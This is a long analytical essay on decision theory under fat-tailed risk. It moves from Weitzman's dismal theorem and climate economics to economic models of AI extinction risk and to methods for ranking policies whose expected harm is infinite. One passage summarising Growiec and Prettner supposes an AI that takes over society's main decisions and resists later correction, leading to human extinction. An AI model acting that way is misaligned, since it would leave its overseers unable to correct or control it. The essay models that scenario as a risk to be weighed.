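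Robert Pindyck (2011) questioned the emphasis on fat tails. According to Millner, Pindyck put an upper limit on marginal utility and found that, depending on the limit, a fat-tailed distribution can be preferable to a thin-tailed one. Weitzman's figures from the same year help explain how. If greenhouse gases stabilise at 700 parts per million, the chance of at least 5°C of warming is 25% under a fat-tailed distribution and 29% under a thin-tailed one with the same median. The chance of at least 10°C is 3.2% under the fat-tailed distribution and 0.1% under the thin-tailed one. If warming beyond 5°C did no further harm, the thin-tailed distribution would be more dangerous because it gives a higher chance of reaching 5°C.

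By 2011 Weitzman had stopped defending the infinity and called it a "side show". Anyone can remove it by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail, but the finite answer then depends heavily on how they do so, as Pindyck's result illustrates. Weitzman's later position is weaker than the theorem and much harder to refute.

### Putting policy back in

Nordhaus points out that the dismal theorem does not include policy. A decision depends on how policy changes expected welfare, and this change may be finite even when expected welfare is not. For instance, if no policy could stop the very largest asteroids, they would not affect the choice between policies.

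Millner's reply is that climate policy does change the tail. It also cannot deliver consumption to the future with certainty, as the argument of Horowitz, Lange and Karp requires, because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that a catastrophe is conceivable under many different policies. Millner therefore lets spending on emissions cuts change the probability distribution of warming. Three assumptions determine whether expected welfare is finite:

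- For large warming T, the probability density falls as T^(−h), and more spending may raise h.
- Consumption falls as T^(−γ), where γ measures how steeply damage rises.
- Utility has the CRRA form, with η above 1.

The loss of utility then grows as T^(γ(η−1)), and warming has a tail index of h − 1. By the power-law test, expected welfare is therefore finite only if

h > 1 + γ(η − 1)

A common climate model gives h = 2. It sets the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 1.2°C divided by 1 − f, where f is the strength of the feedbacks that amplify the warming. If f has a positive probability density at 1, the distribution of warming has a tail index of 1, for the same reason that 1/U does when U is uniform between 0 and 1. The condition then becomes η < 1 + 1/γ. In DICE, γ is 2, so η must be below 1.5. Weitzman has estimated γ at about 6.7, in which case η must be below 1.15. Economists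 commonly use η = 2, which is too high in both cases.

The policy implications depend on how much spending can raise h. With γ = 2 and η = 2, expected welfare is finite only if h is above 3. If h is above 3 at every level of spending, ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. If h rises above 3 only once spending passes some level, the best policy must include at least that much spending. If h never rises above 3, expected welfare is minus infinity under every policy. Millner adds that one could then cut off the distribution at some very high temperature, find the best policy, and repeat this with higher and higher cut-offs. If the best policy converges, it converges to spending all present consumption, which nobody would accept as advice.

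Millner also raises a physical objection to this argument. The formula with f describes warming after the climate has fully adjusted, and a more sensitive climate takes longer to adjust. In a simple model that includes this delay, warming by any given date has an upper limit that grows with the square root of time. The fat tail in temperature exists only in the infinitely distant future, which discounting can make negligible.

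But the infinity doesn't require a fat tail. Standard damage functions leave some consumption at any temperature, which Millner finds absurd. If consumption reaches zero at some finite temperature, and warming has any chance of getting there, expected utility is minus infinity whenever η is 1 or more. The infinity then comes from the utility function's value at zero consumption, so a thinner tail would not remove it. Millner concludes that the objections to the utility function are the ones that succeed.

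### Finite for each person, infinite for society

A utility function that stays finite at zero consumption solves the problem for one person. Millner shows that it may not solve it for society. Suppose that everyone has the same consumption c, but that people differ in a parameter φ, which makes them more averse to low consumption the higher it is:

U(c; φ) = −(v + c)^(−φ)

For any positive v, each person's utility is finite even when c is zero. Suppose φ varies across the population with an exponential distribution of mean 1 (a special case of the gamma distribution that Millner uses), and v is 0.1. At c = 0.2, a person's loss is 0.3^(−φ), or about e^(1.2φ), while the share of people with a given φ falls only as e^(−φ). The total loss is therefore infinite, even though each person's loss is finite. This happens whenever consumption is below about 27% of its present level.

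The most risk-averse people therefore determine society's valuation, even if there are very few of them. Millner infers that even if a sample of people would pay little to avoid a catastrophe, it doesn't follow that society should.

I would not put much weight on the infinity itself, because it requires a population with arbitrarily high values of φ. A real population is finite, so it has a most risk-averse member. The result also depends on how we compare utility between people. Multiplying each person's utility by v^φ leaves their preferences unchanged but puts everyone on a scale from −1 to 0, which makes the total finite.

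### From climate to AI

Both main participants in the debate mentioned AI only in passing. In 2009, Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of threats that might be comparable to climate change, along with pandemics, asteroids and nuclear proliferation. Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" as a possible tail event. Weitzman thought climate change was the most worrying threat, but he called this little more than intuition and gave reasons only for ranking it above genetically modified crops and asteroids. His comparison depended on n + k, because we know a lot about asteroid orbits and past collisions but little about extreme warming. AI would surely rank as low as climate change on that measure.

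The argument about learning from limited data carries over, but its strength depends on the harm function. Take a loss with an exponential distribution, which Carpenter and colleagues use as an example for AI catastrophes, and suppose that nobody knows its mean. If we start from the same kind of prior (with k = 1) and observe n losses with a total of L, the predicted probability of a loss above z is

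(L / (L + z))^n

Uncertainty about the mean turns a thin tail into a power law with index n, the number of observations. Two observations are enough to make expected harm finite if harm equals the loss, and three are enough if harm is the square of the loss. In the dismal theorem no number is enough, because harm grows exponentially in the uncertain quantity. The theorem therefore does not fully apply to an analyst who counts deaths or dollars. But we have not observed any AI catastrophes, and with n = 0 the formula does not give a probability distribution, so the whole tail has to come from the analyst's prior beliefs.

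The result for AI also depends on a floor. Anyone who values AI outcomes using CRRA utility with η above 1 must decide how bad near-zero consumption is, and has no better way than Weitzman did to choose λ for a civilisation.

AI has no equivalent of temperature, which climate scientists can measure, reconstruct over hundreds of thousands of years and model from known physics. Carpenter and colleagues draw this contrast, citing Weitzman's later work on climate tails. They argue that the relevant quantities in climate science are defined and observable, whereas even the list of possible events is incomplete for frontier AI. Millner's condition is useful because researchers can use evidence to argue about h and γ. Perrier's threshold model of AI has similar exponents, but nobody has measured them or even settled what the model's control parameter is. AI also lacks a standard damage function,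 even a flawed one that researchers could criticise.

An AI catastrophe may also cause a different kind of harm. The climate models let consumption fall almost to nothing while the population stays the same, which Millner calls "manifestly absurd". Expected harm is infinite in these models because people go on living with almost nothing. An AI catastrophe might instead kill people who had been prosperous until then, and in Weitzman's model with a floor, death is a finite loss.

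## How do economic models of AI and extinction depend on bounded utility?

Economic models of AI usually treat extinction as a finite loss. They assign death a utility of zero, so if everyone dies, the loss is only the utility people would otherwise have had. The benefit may have no limit, because AI could make consumption grow extremely fast. If utility also grows without limit, the expected net harm of developing AI can be minus infinity, and almost any risk of extinction looks worth taking.

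Whether this can happen depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, η. CRRA utility has a ceiling if η is above 1 and no ceiling if η is 1 or less. When η equals 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption.

### When to stop using a dangerous technology

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption at a rate G per year but has a probability δ per year of killing everyone. After T years of use, consumption is e^(GT) times today's level and the probability of survival is e^(−δT). In this simple version all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. Expected utility is then proportional to

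e^(−δT) · u(e^(GT))

Population and the discount rate multiply both the gains and the losses, so they don't affect the choice of T. Using the AI for one more year adds G · c · u′(c) to utility, where c is consumption, and costs a probability δ of losing u(c). It is therefore best to stop when

u(c) / (c · u′(c)) = G/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer if η is at least 1.

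With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right side is 10, and the results are:

| Risk aversion, η | Years of use | Final consumption, relative to today | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when consumption has risen by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With η = 2, it is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7. If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold falls to 5, and all three versions stop at once because a year of life is already worth more than that. The stopping point depends heavily on the yearly risk, and Jones says that both risk figures are invented.

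At the log-utility optimum, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to raise expected utility by only 12% compared with never using the AI.

These answers are for someone with average American consumption. At a 2% yearly risk and η = 2, a person with half as much would want to use the AI until their consumption had risen by 71%. Their utility is further from its ceiling, so growth is worth more to them.

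### Infinite consumption

In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI, with a one-off probability δ that everyone dies immediately, or continues with 2% growth. In the most extreme version of success, a singularity, consumption immediately becomes infinite.

With log utility, the value of success is then infinite, so policies tie as they did with the St Petersburg disaster. A policy with a 99% chance of extinction is as good as one with a 1% chance, and both are better than any policy without AI. This implies that any risk short of certain annihilation is acceptable, which Jones calls "unappealing".

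When η is above 1, utility has a ceiling and the comparison is possible again. With η = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 at today's consumption and can't exceed 7. At an effective discount rate of 2%, which includes the ordinary risk of dying, ordinary growth would raise the discounted average of utility to 6.5. A singularity would raise it to 7. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1%. With η = 3 it is 2.6%. If AI brings 10% growth instead of a singularity, the highest acceptable risks are 4.9% and 1.9%, so infinite consumption adds little to the risk worth accepting.

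But a planner whose utility has a ceiling may still accept a high risk of extinction. With η = 1.01, the ceiling is 106, so far above the present utility of 6 that the planner accepts a 93% chance of extinction in return for a singularity. The planner's caution depends on how close present utility is to the ceiling. The value of a year of life gives some evidence about this at present levels of consumption, but nobody has observed how people value consumption a million times higher.

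A limit on consumption would also make the log-utility answer finite. If success multiplied consumption by a thousand and consumption then stayed constant, the acceptable risk in the same model would be 46%. It would be 65% for a factor of a million and 79% for a factor of a trillion. With η = 2, it would be about 7% for all three factors.

### The ceiling does not limit how long people live

In these models the ceiling applies to utility per year, so total utility can still grow if people live longer. Jones considers an AI that brings 10% growth and also halves the ordinary death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. The lower death rate raises the acceptable extinction risk from 4.9% to 29% for η = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for η = 3.

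Putting more weight on the future strengthens this effect. Jones lowers the discount rate until the effective rate, including mortality, is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. In the singularity case, the planner then accepts a risk of about 91%, even with η = 3. As the effective rate with AI approaches zero, the value of adopting AI goes to infinity even though utility is bounded, while the value of not adopting it stays finite.

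If AI does not lengthen lives, less discounting instead pushes the acceptable risk towards zero, because extinction destroys a longer future and the singularity adds only a little value to each year of it.

### Fast growth that lasts for ever

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and that takes over the main decisions in society. In the best scenario, it pursues human welfare, corrects its goals when they turn out to be mistaken, and makes consumption grow by 5% to 40% a year for ever. If its goals are wrong from the start, everyone dies immediately. If they are right at first but it resists later correction, everyone dies later. The overall probability of doom is

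p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the probability that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong at the start, and p₄ that it can't be corrected. Setting all four to 50% gives 19%. Growiec and Prettner do not try to predict these probabilities. They ask how much risk a planner acting for humanity would accept, compared with 1.75% growth and no such AI.

With a discount rate of 3% and AI growth of 30%, they find:

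| Risk aversion, η | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | after 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | after 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | after 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | after 379 years |

The first row contains an infinity even though consumption is finite at every date. If consumption grows at a constant rate G and η is below 1, utility eventually grows at a rate of (1 − η)G. Discounting at a rate r makes its total finite only if

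r > (1 − η)G

With η = 0.7, total discounted utility is finite only if the discount rate is above about 0.5% for ordinary growth of 1.75%, or above 9% for growth of 30%. A discount rate of 3% therefore makes the total finite without AI and infinite with it. Log utility rises by the same amount each year under constant growth, so any positive discount rate keeps the total finite. The same is true when η is above 1, because utility levels off.

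If the discount rate is only 0.2%, lifetime utility for η = 0.7 is infinite even under ordinary growth. Growiec and Prettner mark the choice about immediate extinction as "not defined" in this case. Strictly, each option has a value of plus infinity, and only the difference between them is undefined. If AI is instead certain to cause extinction on some later date, lifetime utility with AI is finite and the planner rejects it, even if that date is a million years away. A planner with the same utility function therefore accepts a 99% risk of immediate extinction at one discount rate and rejects certain extinction at any later date at another.

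An extinction risk of δ per year acts like additional discounting. In Jones's first model, if (1 − η)G is greater than δ, expected utility rises without limit the longer the AI is used. With η = 0.7, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, using the AI for 100 years leaves a 37% chance of survival and raises expected utility from 6 to 26. Using it for 300 years leaves a 5% chance of survival but raises expected utility to more than 1,300. The planner therefore has no best time to stop, even though continued use makes extinction almost certain.

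Physical limits would presumably end growth of 30% a year. A slowdown would make total discounted utility finite, but the answer would depend on when growth slowed. With η = 0.7 and a 3% discount rate, discounted utility grows by about 6% a year during the boom, so another century of the boom multiplies the total by roughly 400.

### Does only unbounded utility overturn the case for caution?

Growiec and Prettner regard η = 1.5 as realistic and conclude that a planner would accept almost no risk of extinction. They write that only unbounded utility can overturn this result. This claim is too strong, because their very low estimates of acceptable risk also depend on where they place the zero of the utility scale.

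They set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which puts utility at 99.5% of its ceiling when η is 1.5. In Jones's model with η = 2, utility is at 86% of its ceiling. Their results also imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, while Jones uses 6, based on American data. If we use 6 and keep the rest of their model, the acceptable chance of immediate extinction rises from 0.28% to about 16%, with utility still bounded.

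Longer lives are another exception. Growiec and Prettner reply that AI could lower the risk of extinction from other causes, but that those causes pose a tiny risk compared with AI. This doesn't address Jones's result, which comes from reducing ordinary deaths, which are far more common than extinctions.

They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the danger entirely, assuming that risky AI will otherwise go ahead. They give detailed results only for log utility. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. In the best scenario, the discounted average of log consumption is about 20.8. A 10% chance of losing everything lowers the expected value of that average by a tenth, or 2.08, which is equivalent to giving up 87.5% of consumption. Avoiding certain extinction a century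 after the takeover is worth 92%. Even a 1% chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later justifies giving up 25%.

These figures are the most that complete safety would be worth, so they don't determine how much a government should spend on research that may only partly work. But they show that unbounded utility need not make a planner indifferent to safety. As long as the totals are finite, a larger potential gain is also a reason to spend more to protect it.

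### Unbounded benefits against unbounded harms

Both models exclude unbounded harm by assumption. Extinction has a utility of zero, and Growiec and Prettner assume that survivors' consumption never falls below the minimum. Without such assumptions, log utility is unbounded in both directions. If consumption starts at C₀ and grows at a constant rate G, lifetime log utility is

(ln C₀)/r + G/r²

This is linear in G, so it has an expectation only if G does. Suppose AI's effect on growth is uncertain, and its distribution has power-law tails with an index of 1 or less for both very fast growth and very fast decline. The expected benefit and expected harm are then both infinite, so expected net harm is undefined, however unlikely decline is.

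Capping the benefits alone would make expected net harm infinite instead. No choice of η gives CRRA utility both a ceiling and a floor. It has no ceiling when η is below 1, no floor when η is above 1 (the feature behind the dismal theorem), and neither when η equals 1. Giving death a utility of zero sets a floor only if no outcome is worse than death. A model that allows unlimited suffering would need a separate limit on harm, and whether such a limit is justified is partly a philosophical question.

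### How other recent models treat the bound

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), whether humanity has any chance of surviving in the long run depends on bounded utility. Technology makes the world richer but more dangerous, and a planner can give up some consumption to make it safer. If η is above 1, extra consumption loses value quickly while the value of the future levels off below a ceiling, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the yearly risk eventually falls exponentially. With η = 1.5, the paper's illustrative simulation gives a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe from now on.

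With log utility, the yearly risk falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. The sum of these risks grows slowly but without limit, so a catastrophe is certain eventually. With η below 1, the yearly risk settles at a constant level, so a catastrophe is again certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also have to impose a minimum discount rate in that case, because otherwise the model may have no best policy.

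Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, avoids the problem of unlimited benefits by assuming that AI development will go ahead and asking only how much to spend on making it safer. The model sets η to 2 and takes the value of a life from US policy, at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. If the extinction risk over the next decade is 1% and spending could remove half of it, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also draws the uncertain inputs at random from fixed ranges, each with a maximum, so the average can't be infinite. That average is 8.1%, although a third of the draws justify no spending.

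These figures count only people now alive. Adding future people equal in number to the present population raises the 15.8% figure to 29.5%. The same formula gives about 93% for the 10^14 future people in the cautious estimate by Greaves and colleagues, so the result again depends on a limit, this time on how many people are counted.

Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence uses CRRA utility over quality-adjusted years of life, with a coefficient of only 0.26. This function is unbounded, but the totals are finite because the model fixes life expectancy after a successful launch and limits how much better life can become. If we apply the function, without discounting, to a choice between a certain 40 years of life and a gamble on 1,400, the acceptable risk of death is 93%, compared with 97% under linear utility. The best launch date depends less on how good life would be after a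 successful launch. Once that life is good enough, the best date is roughly the one that gives people the highest chance of reaching it, and making that life a thousand times better hardly changes the date.

The newest of these models reports benefits and the risk of catastrophe separately, so it needs no limit on utility. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies rules that limit both the monthly risk of losing control of AI and the delay in developing it. Under one policy, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original path of development. In the main scenario, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. A government can't use the model to determine whether the reduction in risk is worth that loss.

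## Can two policies be ranked when neither has a finite expected harm?

If two policies have infinite expected harm, comparing them by expected harm gives a tie. Their probability distributions may still differ, and that difference is often enough to rank them.

An invented example makes it easier to compare the methods. Under a baseline policy for AI, there is a 90% chance of no catastrophe, in which case AI causes 1,000 deaths through ordinary accidents and misuse. There is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10,000 people, with a death toll that follows a power law with tail index 1. For any x of 10,000 or more,

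Pr(harm > x) = 1,000/x

Suppose the death toll has no upper limit because future people count, as in Wilkinson's settlement model. Expected harm is then infinite under the baseline, and also under each of four alternatives:

- Upkeep prevents 500 deaths in every scenario, for instance through better reporting of faults.
- Halving cuts the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 5% and changes nothing else.
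- Gamble also cuts it to 5%, but does so by concentrating development in one well-guarded laboratory. Failures that do escape tend to be larger, and the tail index falls to 0.9.
- Delay postpones the most dangerous systems. It costs 2,000 lives in every scenario, because medical advances arrive later, and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9%.

### Stochastic dominance

One policy stochastically dominates another if it is never more likely to exceed a given level of harm and is less likely to exceed at least one level. Upkeep dominates the baseline because its chance of exceeding x deaths is the baseline's chance of exceeding x + 500. Halving also dominates the baseline because its chance of exceeding any x above 10,000 is 500/x instead of 1,000/x.

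These rankings need very few assumptions. They don't require analysts to calculate an average or match scenarios under one policy to scenarios under the other. They also hold for every increasing harm function, so analysts can agree on them even if they disagree about how much worse a large disaster is than a small one. Halving would dominate the baseline at any tail index, provided the index was the same under both policies.

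Dominance does not rank Gamble against the baseline, because Gamble's chance of exceeding x deaths, 0.05 · (10,000/x)^0.9, is lower than the baseline's up to about 10 million deaths and higher beyond that. It does not rank Delay either, because Delay is certain to kill more than 2,000 people, while the baseline has a 10% chance of doing so, but Delay is less likely than the baseline to exceed any level above 20,000.

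If positive numbers stand for net harm, dominance can rank the Pasadena game against the Altadena game, which expected value theory cannot do. The Altadena game does one more unit of harm at every outcome, so it is worse, even if separate coins decide the two games. But dominance does not rank the Pasadena game against having no effect, since the game can turn out better or worse than that.

Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, defends stochastic dominance as central to what rational choice means, though it has some odd consequences. Suppose a St Petersburg disaster is about to happen, which will kill 2 people with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. Someone offers to toss one more coin that will either double the death toll or cancel it. With the extra toss, the toll is 0 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. The only change is that 0 replaces 2,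 so by stochastic dominance we should accept the offer, even though it looks like an even bet. We should also accept the same offer with the two sides of the coin swapped. Both offers are therefore better than the original disaster, yet in every scenario the original toll is the average of the tolls under the two offers. Meacham accepts this, and concludes that some principles about fair bets and averages hold only when the number of outcomes is finite.

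Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009) used a similar case to disprove the idea that options with the same distribution are equally good. Suppose the extra coin either doubles the toll or sets it to 2. Whichever side doubles it, the toll has the same distribution as in the original disaster. But if we add the tolls from both versions and subtract the original toll twice, we get 2 in every scenario. If exchanging one disaster for another with the same distribution made no difference, the two exchanges together should make no difference either.

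Meacham replies that the proof wrongly treats "neither is preferred" as "equally good". The change from the original toll to the new one can be hugely positive or hugely negative, and its expectation is undefined. We may have no preference between that change and no change, but it doesn't follow that they have the same value. This diagnosis seems right to me, but it means accepting that some options are incomparable.

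### Averaging the differences

Mark Colyvan, who devised the Petrograd game, proposed averaging the difference between two options instead of comparing their averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the formula, which for harm becomes

Σ Pr(s) · (harm of A in scenario s − harm of B in scenario s)

If the result is negative, A is better. This method breaks the tie between the Petrograd and St Petersburg games, but only if the same coin tosses determine both payoffs. It also assumes that each scenario has the same probability under both options, but most AI policies are meant to change those probabilities.

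A later version, which Meacham develops, avoids both problems by matching outcomes by rank. It compares the median harm under A with the median harm under B, the 99th percentile with the 99th percentile, and so on. If Q(P) is the quantile of harm at probability P, the relative expectation is

D(A, B) = ∫ (Q_A(P) − Q_B(P)) dP, from 0 to 1

Under the baseline, Q(P) is 1,000 up to P = 0.9 and 1,000/(1 − P) above that. Upkeep is 500 lower everywhere, so D is −500. Halving's quantile is 500/(1 − P) above P = 0.95, so the gap there is also 500/(1 − P), and its integral is infinite. D is therefore minus infinity and Halving is better. (Meacham allows infinite values of D, which Colyvan's original theory did not.)

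At the 99th percentile, Gamble leads to about 60,000 deaths, compared with 100,000 under the baseline. But the death toll that has a one-in-a-million chance of being exceeded is 1.7 billion under Gamble and 1 billion under the baseline. The quantiles at which Gamble does better contribute only −2,380 deaths to D, while those at which it does worse contribute plus infinity, so Gamble is worse than the baseline.

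For Delay, the gap in the far tail is 2,000 − 100/(1 − P). The first term is the harm Delay is certain to cause, and the second is the reduction in harm from making catastrophe less likely. The second term has an infinite integral, so D is minus infinity and Delay is better.

D is undefined when its positive and negative parts are both infinite. This happens when we compare the Pasadena game with no effect, because D is then the undefined expectation of the game. Wilkinson points out that it also happens when a policy changes the probability that humanity survives to have a future whose good and bad tails both have infinite averages. When two policies involve only harm, D is undefined only if their tails cross infinitely many times.

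### Averaging over repeated plays

Weak expectations do assign a number to the Pasadena game. Kenny Easwaran introduced them in *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), suggesting that the long-run results of repeated plays may constrain the value of a single play. Let A_n be the average result of n independent plays. The weak expectation is the number w such that, for every margin e above zero,

Pr(|A_n − w| < e) → 1 as n → ∞

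An ordinary finite expectation requires more. The running average in a single endless series of plays must settle at w with probability 1. In the Pasadena game it never settles, because every so often a huge payoff moves it away from w. But at any particular late stage, it is very probably close to w.

Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, give two conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for a finite weak expectation. The first is that

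x · Pr(|X| > x) → 0 as x → ∞

The second condition is that the expectation approaches w when we set all payoffs larger than n to zero and then raise n. For the Pasadena game, the product in the first condition is 1/n at the payoff of size 2ⁿ/n, so it goes to zero. The truncated expectations are the partial sums of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …, so w is ln 2, or about 0.69.

None of the five AI policies has a finite weak expectation. Under the baseline, the product x · 1,000/x stays at 1,000 however large x becomes, and every power-law tail with an index of 1 or less fails in the same way. The average harm over repeated plays would grow without limit. Vallentyne and Lauwers extend the approach to infinite values, but this gives all five policies the same value, plus infinity. They stress that two options with infinite value need not be equally good, and use a form of relative expectation to distinguish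 them.

Alexander (2011) also disputes the motivation for weak expectations. He uses a modified Pasadena game in *Expectations and choiceworthiness* to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth. This is a serious objection when the harm is extinction, which can't happen repeatedly and average out.

### Trimming both ends equally

Wilkinson's invariant value theory leaves out the same small probability ε at each end of the distribution, averages the rest, and then lets ε shrink to zero:

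IV(A) = lim ∫ Q_A(P) dP, from ε to 1 − ε, as ε → 0

With ε = 0.01, for example, this leaves out the best 1% and the worst 1% of outcomes. The Cauchy distribution gets a value of 0, because its positive and negative outcomes cancel at every ε. The Pasadena game gets ln 2, because the theory gives the same value as the weak expectation wherever one exists.

The five AI policies all have an invariant value of plus infinity. Wilkinson therefore also gives a relative version, which applies the same trimming to the difference between two quantile functions:

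IV*(A, B) = lim ∫ (Q_A(P) − Q_B(P)) dP, from ε to 1 − ε, as ε → 0

In these examples, trimming gives the same results as relative expectations: −500 for Upkeep, minus infinity for Halving and Delay, and plus infinity for Gamble. Trimming changes the result only when the gap between two options is infinite in both directions, which mostly happens with net harm.

Even then, the results can be extremely sensitive to small changes in probability. If the good and bad tails are equally heavy and equally likely, they cancel, and the invariant value of Wilkinson's skewed game is 0. The value becomes plus infinity if bad outcomes are even slightly more likely than good ones, and minus infinity if good outcomes are slightly more likely. The theory can rank a policy that affects the long-run future, but the ranking may depend on whether an analyst puts the probability of a good future at 49% or 51%.

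The trimmed average sometimes has no limit as ε shrinks. In Baker's Alternating St Petersburg game, it keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3, so the theory can't rank the game against a guaranteed harm of 1/2.

### Two objections to invariant values

Invariant value theory violates the independence axiom, one of the standard axioms behind expected utility theory. The axiom requires that if A is at least as good as B, then A mixed with a third option is at least as good as B mixed with that option in the same proportions.

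A numerical example shows the violation. Suppose policy G has a net harm with Pr(G > x) = Pr(G < −x) = 1/(2x) for x of 1 or more. By symmetry its invariant value is 0, so it ties with having no effect. Now suppose that our choice matters only if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, there is a 50% chance that nothing happens and a 50% chance of a disaster with a tail index of 1, starting at 1, whatever we chose. Independence requires the tie to remain. But if we choose G, the combined distribution has a tail of 1/(2x) on the harm side and 1/(4x) on the benefit side. Cutting off equal probabilities on both sides then means counting harms up to twice the size of the largest benefits counted. The disaster therefore makes G come out worse by (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, even though G does nothing to cause it.

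Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, replies with an impossibility result. A theory that obeys the independence axiom in every case has to break other conditions that, taken together, look equally plausible. Giving up independence may therefore be reasonable, but someone who finds the axiom compelling could equally give up one of the other conditions.

The other objection is that the order of summation seems arbitrary. The theory starts at the median and works outwards at the same speed in both directions, but one could start at the 33rd percentile, move twice as fast towards the top, and get a different value. Wilkinson answers that only the equal-speed order assigns every symmetric distribution the value at its centre. Invariant value theory thus turns the assumption that good and bad futures "cancel out" into a principle. The strength of this reply depends on whether we should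 be indifferent between a certain outcome and a symmetric spread around it when both sides of the spread have infinite averages.

Goodsell's *Symmetries of Value* (2025) gives some independent support for that indifference. Goodsell assumes that reversing the value of every outcome reverses the ranking of options. A symmetric gamble is unchanged by the reversal, so it can be neither better nor worse than zero. Combined with stochastic dominance, independence and a continuity assumption, the reversal assumption gives the Pasadena game a value of ln 2.

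The same principles (without continuity) also settle the Alternating St Petersburg game. With probability 1/2 the game ends with a harm of 2, and otherwise it starts again with every payoff multiplied by −2. Its value V must then satisfy

V = ½ · 2 + ½ · (−2V) = 1 − V

so V is 1/2. Goodsell proves that the principles are consistent, but they include the assumption that every pair of options is comparable. Luc Lauwers has shown that this assumption, given the others, is unacceptable from a constructivist point of view in mathematics. A complete ranking may exist without anyone being able to specify it, which limits its use to a policymaker.

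### Raising a cap

The two objections to invariant values matter little for the four AI policies, because each policy's difference from the baseline is infinite in at most one direction. A simpler method, called an overtaking test, gives the same rankings. It counts every harm above some cap as equal to the cap, compares the two policies' expected harms, and then raises the cap. A policy ranks higher if it eventually becomes better and stays better by more than some fixed margin. Goodsell describes a closely related test.

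The table shows the expected harm of each policy minus that of the baseline, in deaths:

| Cap on deaths | Upkeep | Halving | Gamble | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | −500 | −3,900 | −2,380 | +1,220 |
| 8 billion | −500 | −7,250 | +420 | +550 |
| 100 trillion | −500 | −11,960 | +21,500 | −390 |
| Raised without limit | −500 | −∞ | +∞ | −∞ |

Upkeep and Halving dominate the baseline, so they are better than it at every cap shown. Gamble is better than the baseline until the cap reaches about 5 billion deaths, and worse above that. Delay is worse than the baseline until the cap reaches about 2 trillion deaths. An analyst who counts only people now alive would therefore reject Delay, which ranks above the baseline in the test only because of harms far larger than the death of everyone now alive.

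The overtaking test satisfies independence, because an expectation under a fixed cap is an ordinary weighted average. If the cap applies to benefits as well as harms, the test also gives the Pasadena game a value of ln 2. It can't compare the Alternating St Petersburg game with a guaranteed harm of 1/2, for the same reason that invariant value theory can't.

Goodsell's version of the cap leaves out outcomes beyond the limit instead of counting them at the limit, which can mislead when the distribution has jumps. For example, a limit of 1,024 deaths includes the St Petersburg outcome of 1,024 but excludes the corresponding Petrograd outcome of 1,025. The Petrograd disaster then looks no worse, although it kills one more person in every scenario. Easwaran's later "principal value" theory also leaves out large outcomes, so it needs an extra stability condition. Wilkinson adopted trimming by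 probability partly to avoid that condition.

The methods compare as follows, with "better" and "worse" relative to the baseline:

| Method | Upkeep | Halving | Gamble | Delay | Value of Pasadena game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | better | better | no ranking | no ranking | none |
| Relative expectations | better | better | worse | better | none |
| Weak expectations | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking | 0.69 |
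| Invariant values (relative version) | better | better | worse | better | 0.69 |
| Overtaking | better | better | worse | better | 0.69 |

### The heavier tail always loses

Gamble ranks below the baseline because its tail index is 0.9 instead of 1, and no reduction in the probability of catastrophe could make up for that. Suppose Gamble cut the probability to one in a billion. For any given level of harm up to about 10^84 deaths, far above Bostrom's figure of 10^58 lives, Gamble would then be less likely than the baseline to exceed that level. It would still rank as worse under relative expectations, invariant values and the overtaking test.

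The ranking therefore depends on the parameter we know least about. Several hundred extreme events are barely enough to distinguish an index of 0.9 from an index of 1, and there have been no AI catastrophes. Uncertainty about the index makes this worse, because each policy is in effect judged by the heaviest tail to which the analyst gives any probability. If an analyst gives a 1% probability to the baseline's index being 0.8, and is sure that Gamble's is 0.9, Gamble now ranks above the baseline.

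But not knowing the index matters much less if the policy does not change it. Halving dominates the baseline for every possible index, so it also dominates when we average over our uncertainty about the index. For policies like this, analysts need to ask whether the intervention could make the worst outcomes worse, rather than what the index is. They should ask this about Gamble, for example, because it concentrates development in one laboratory.

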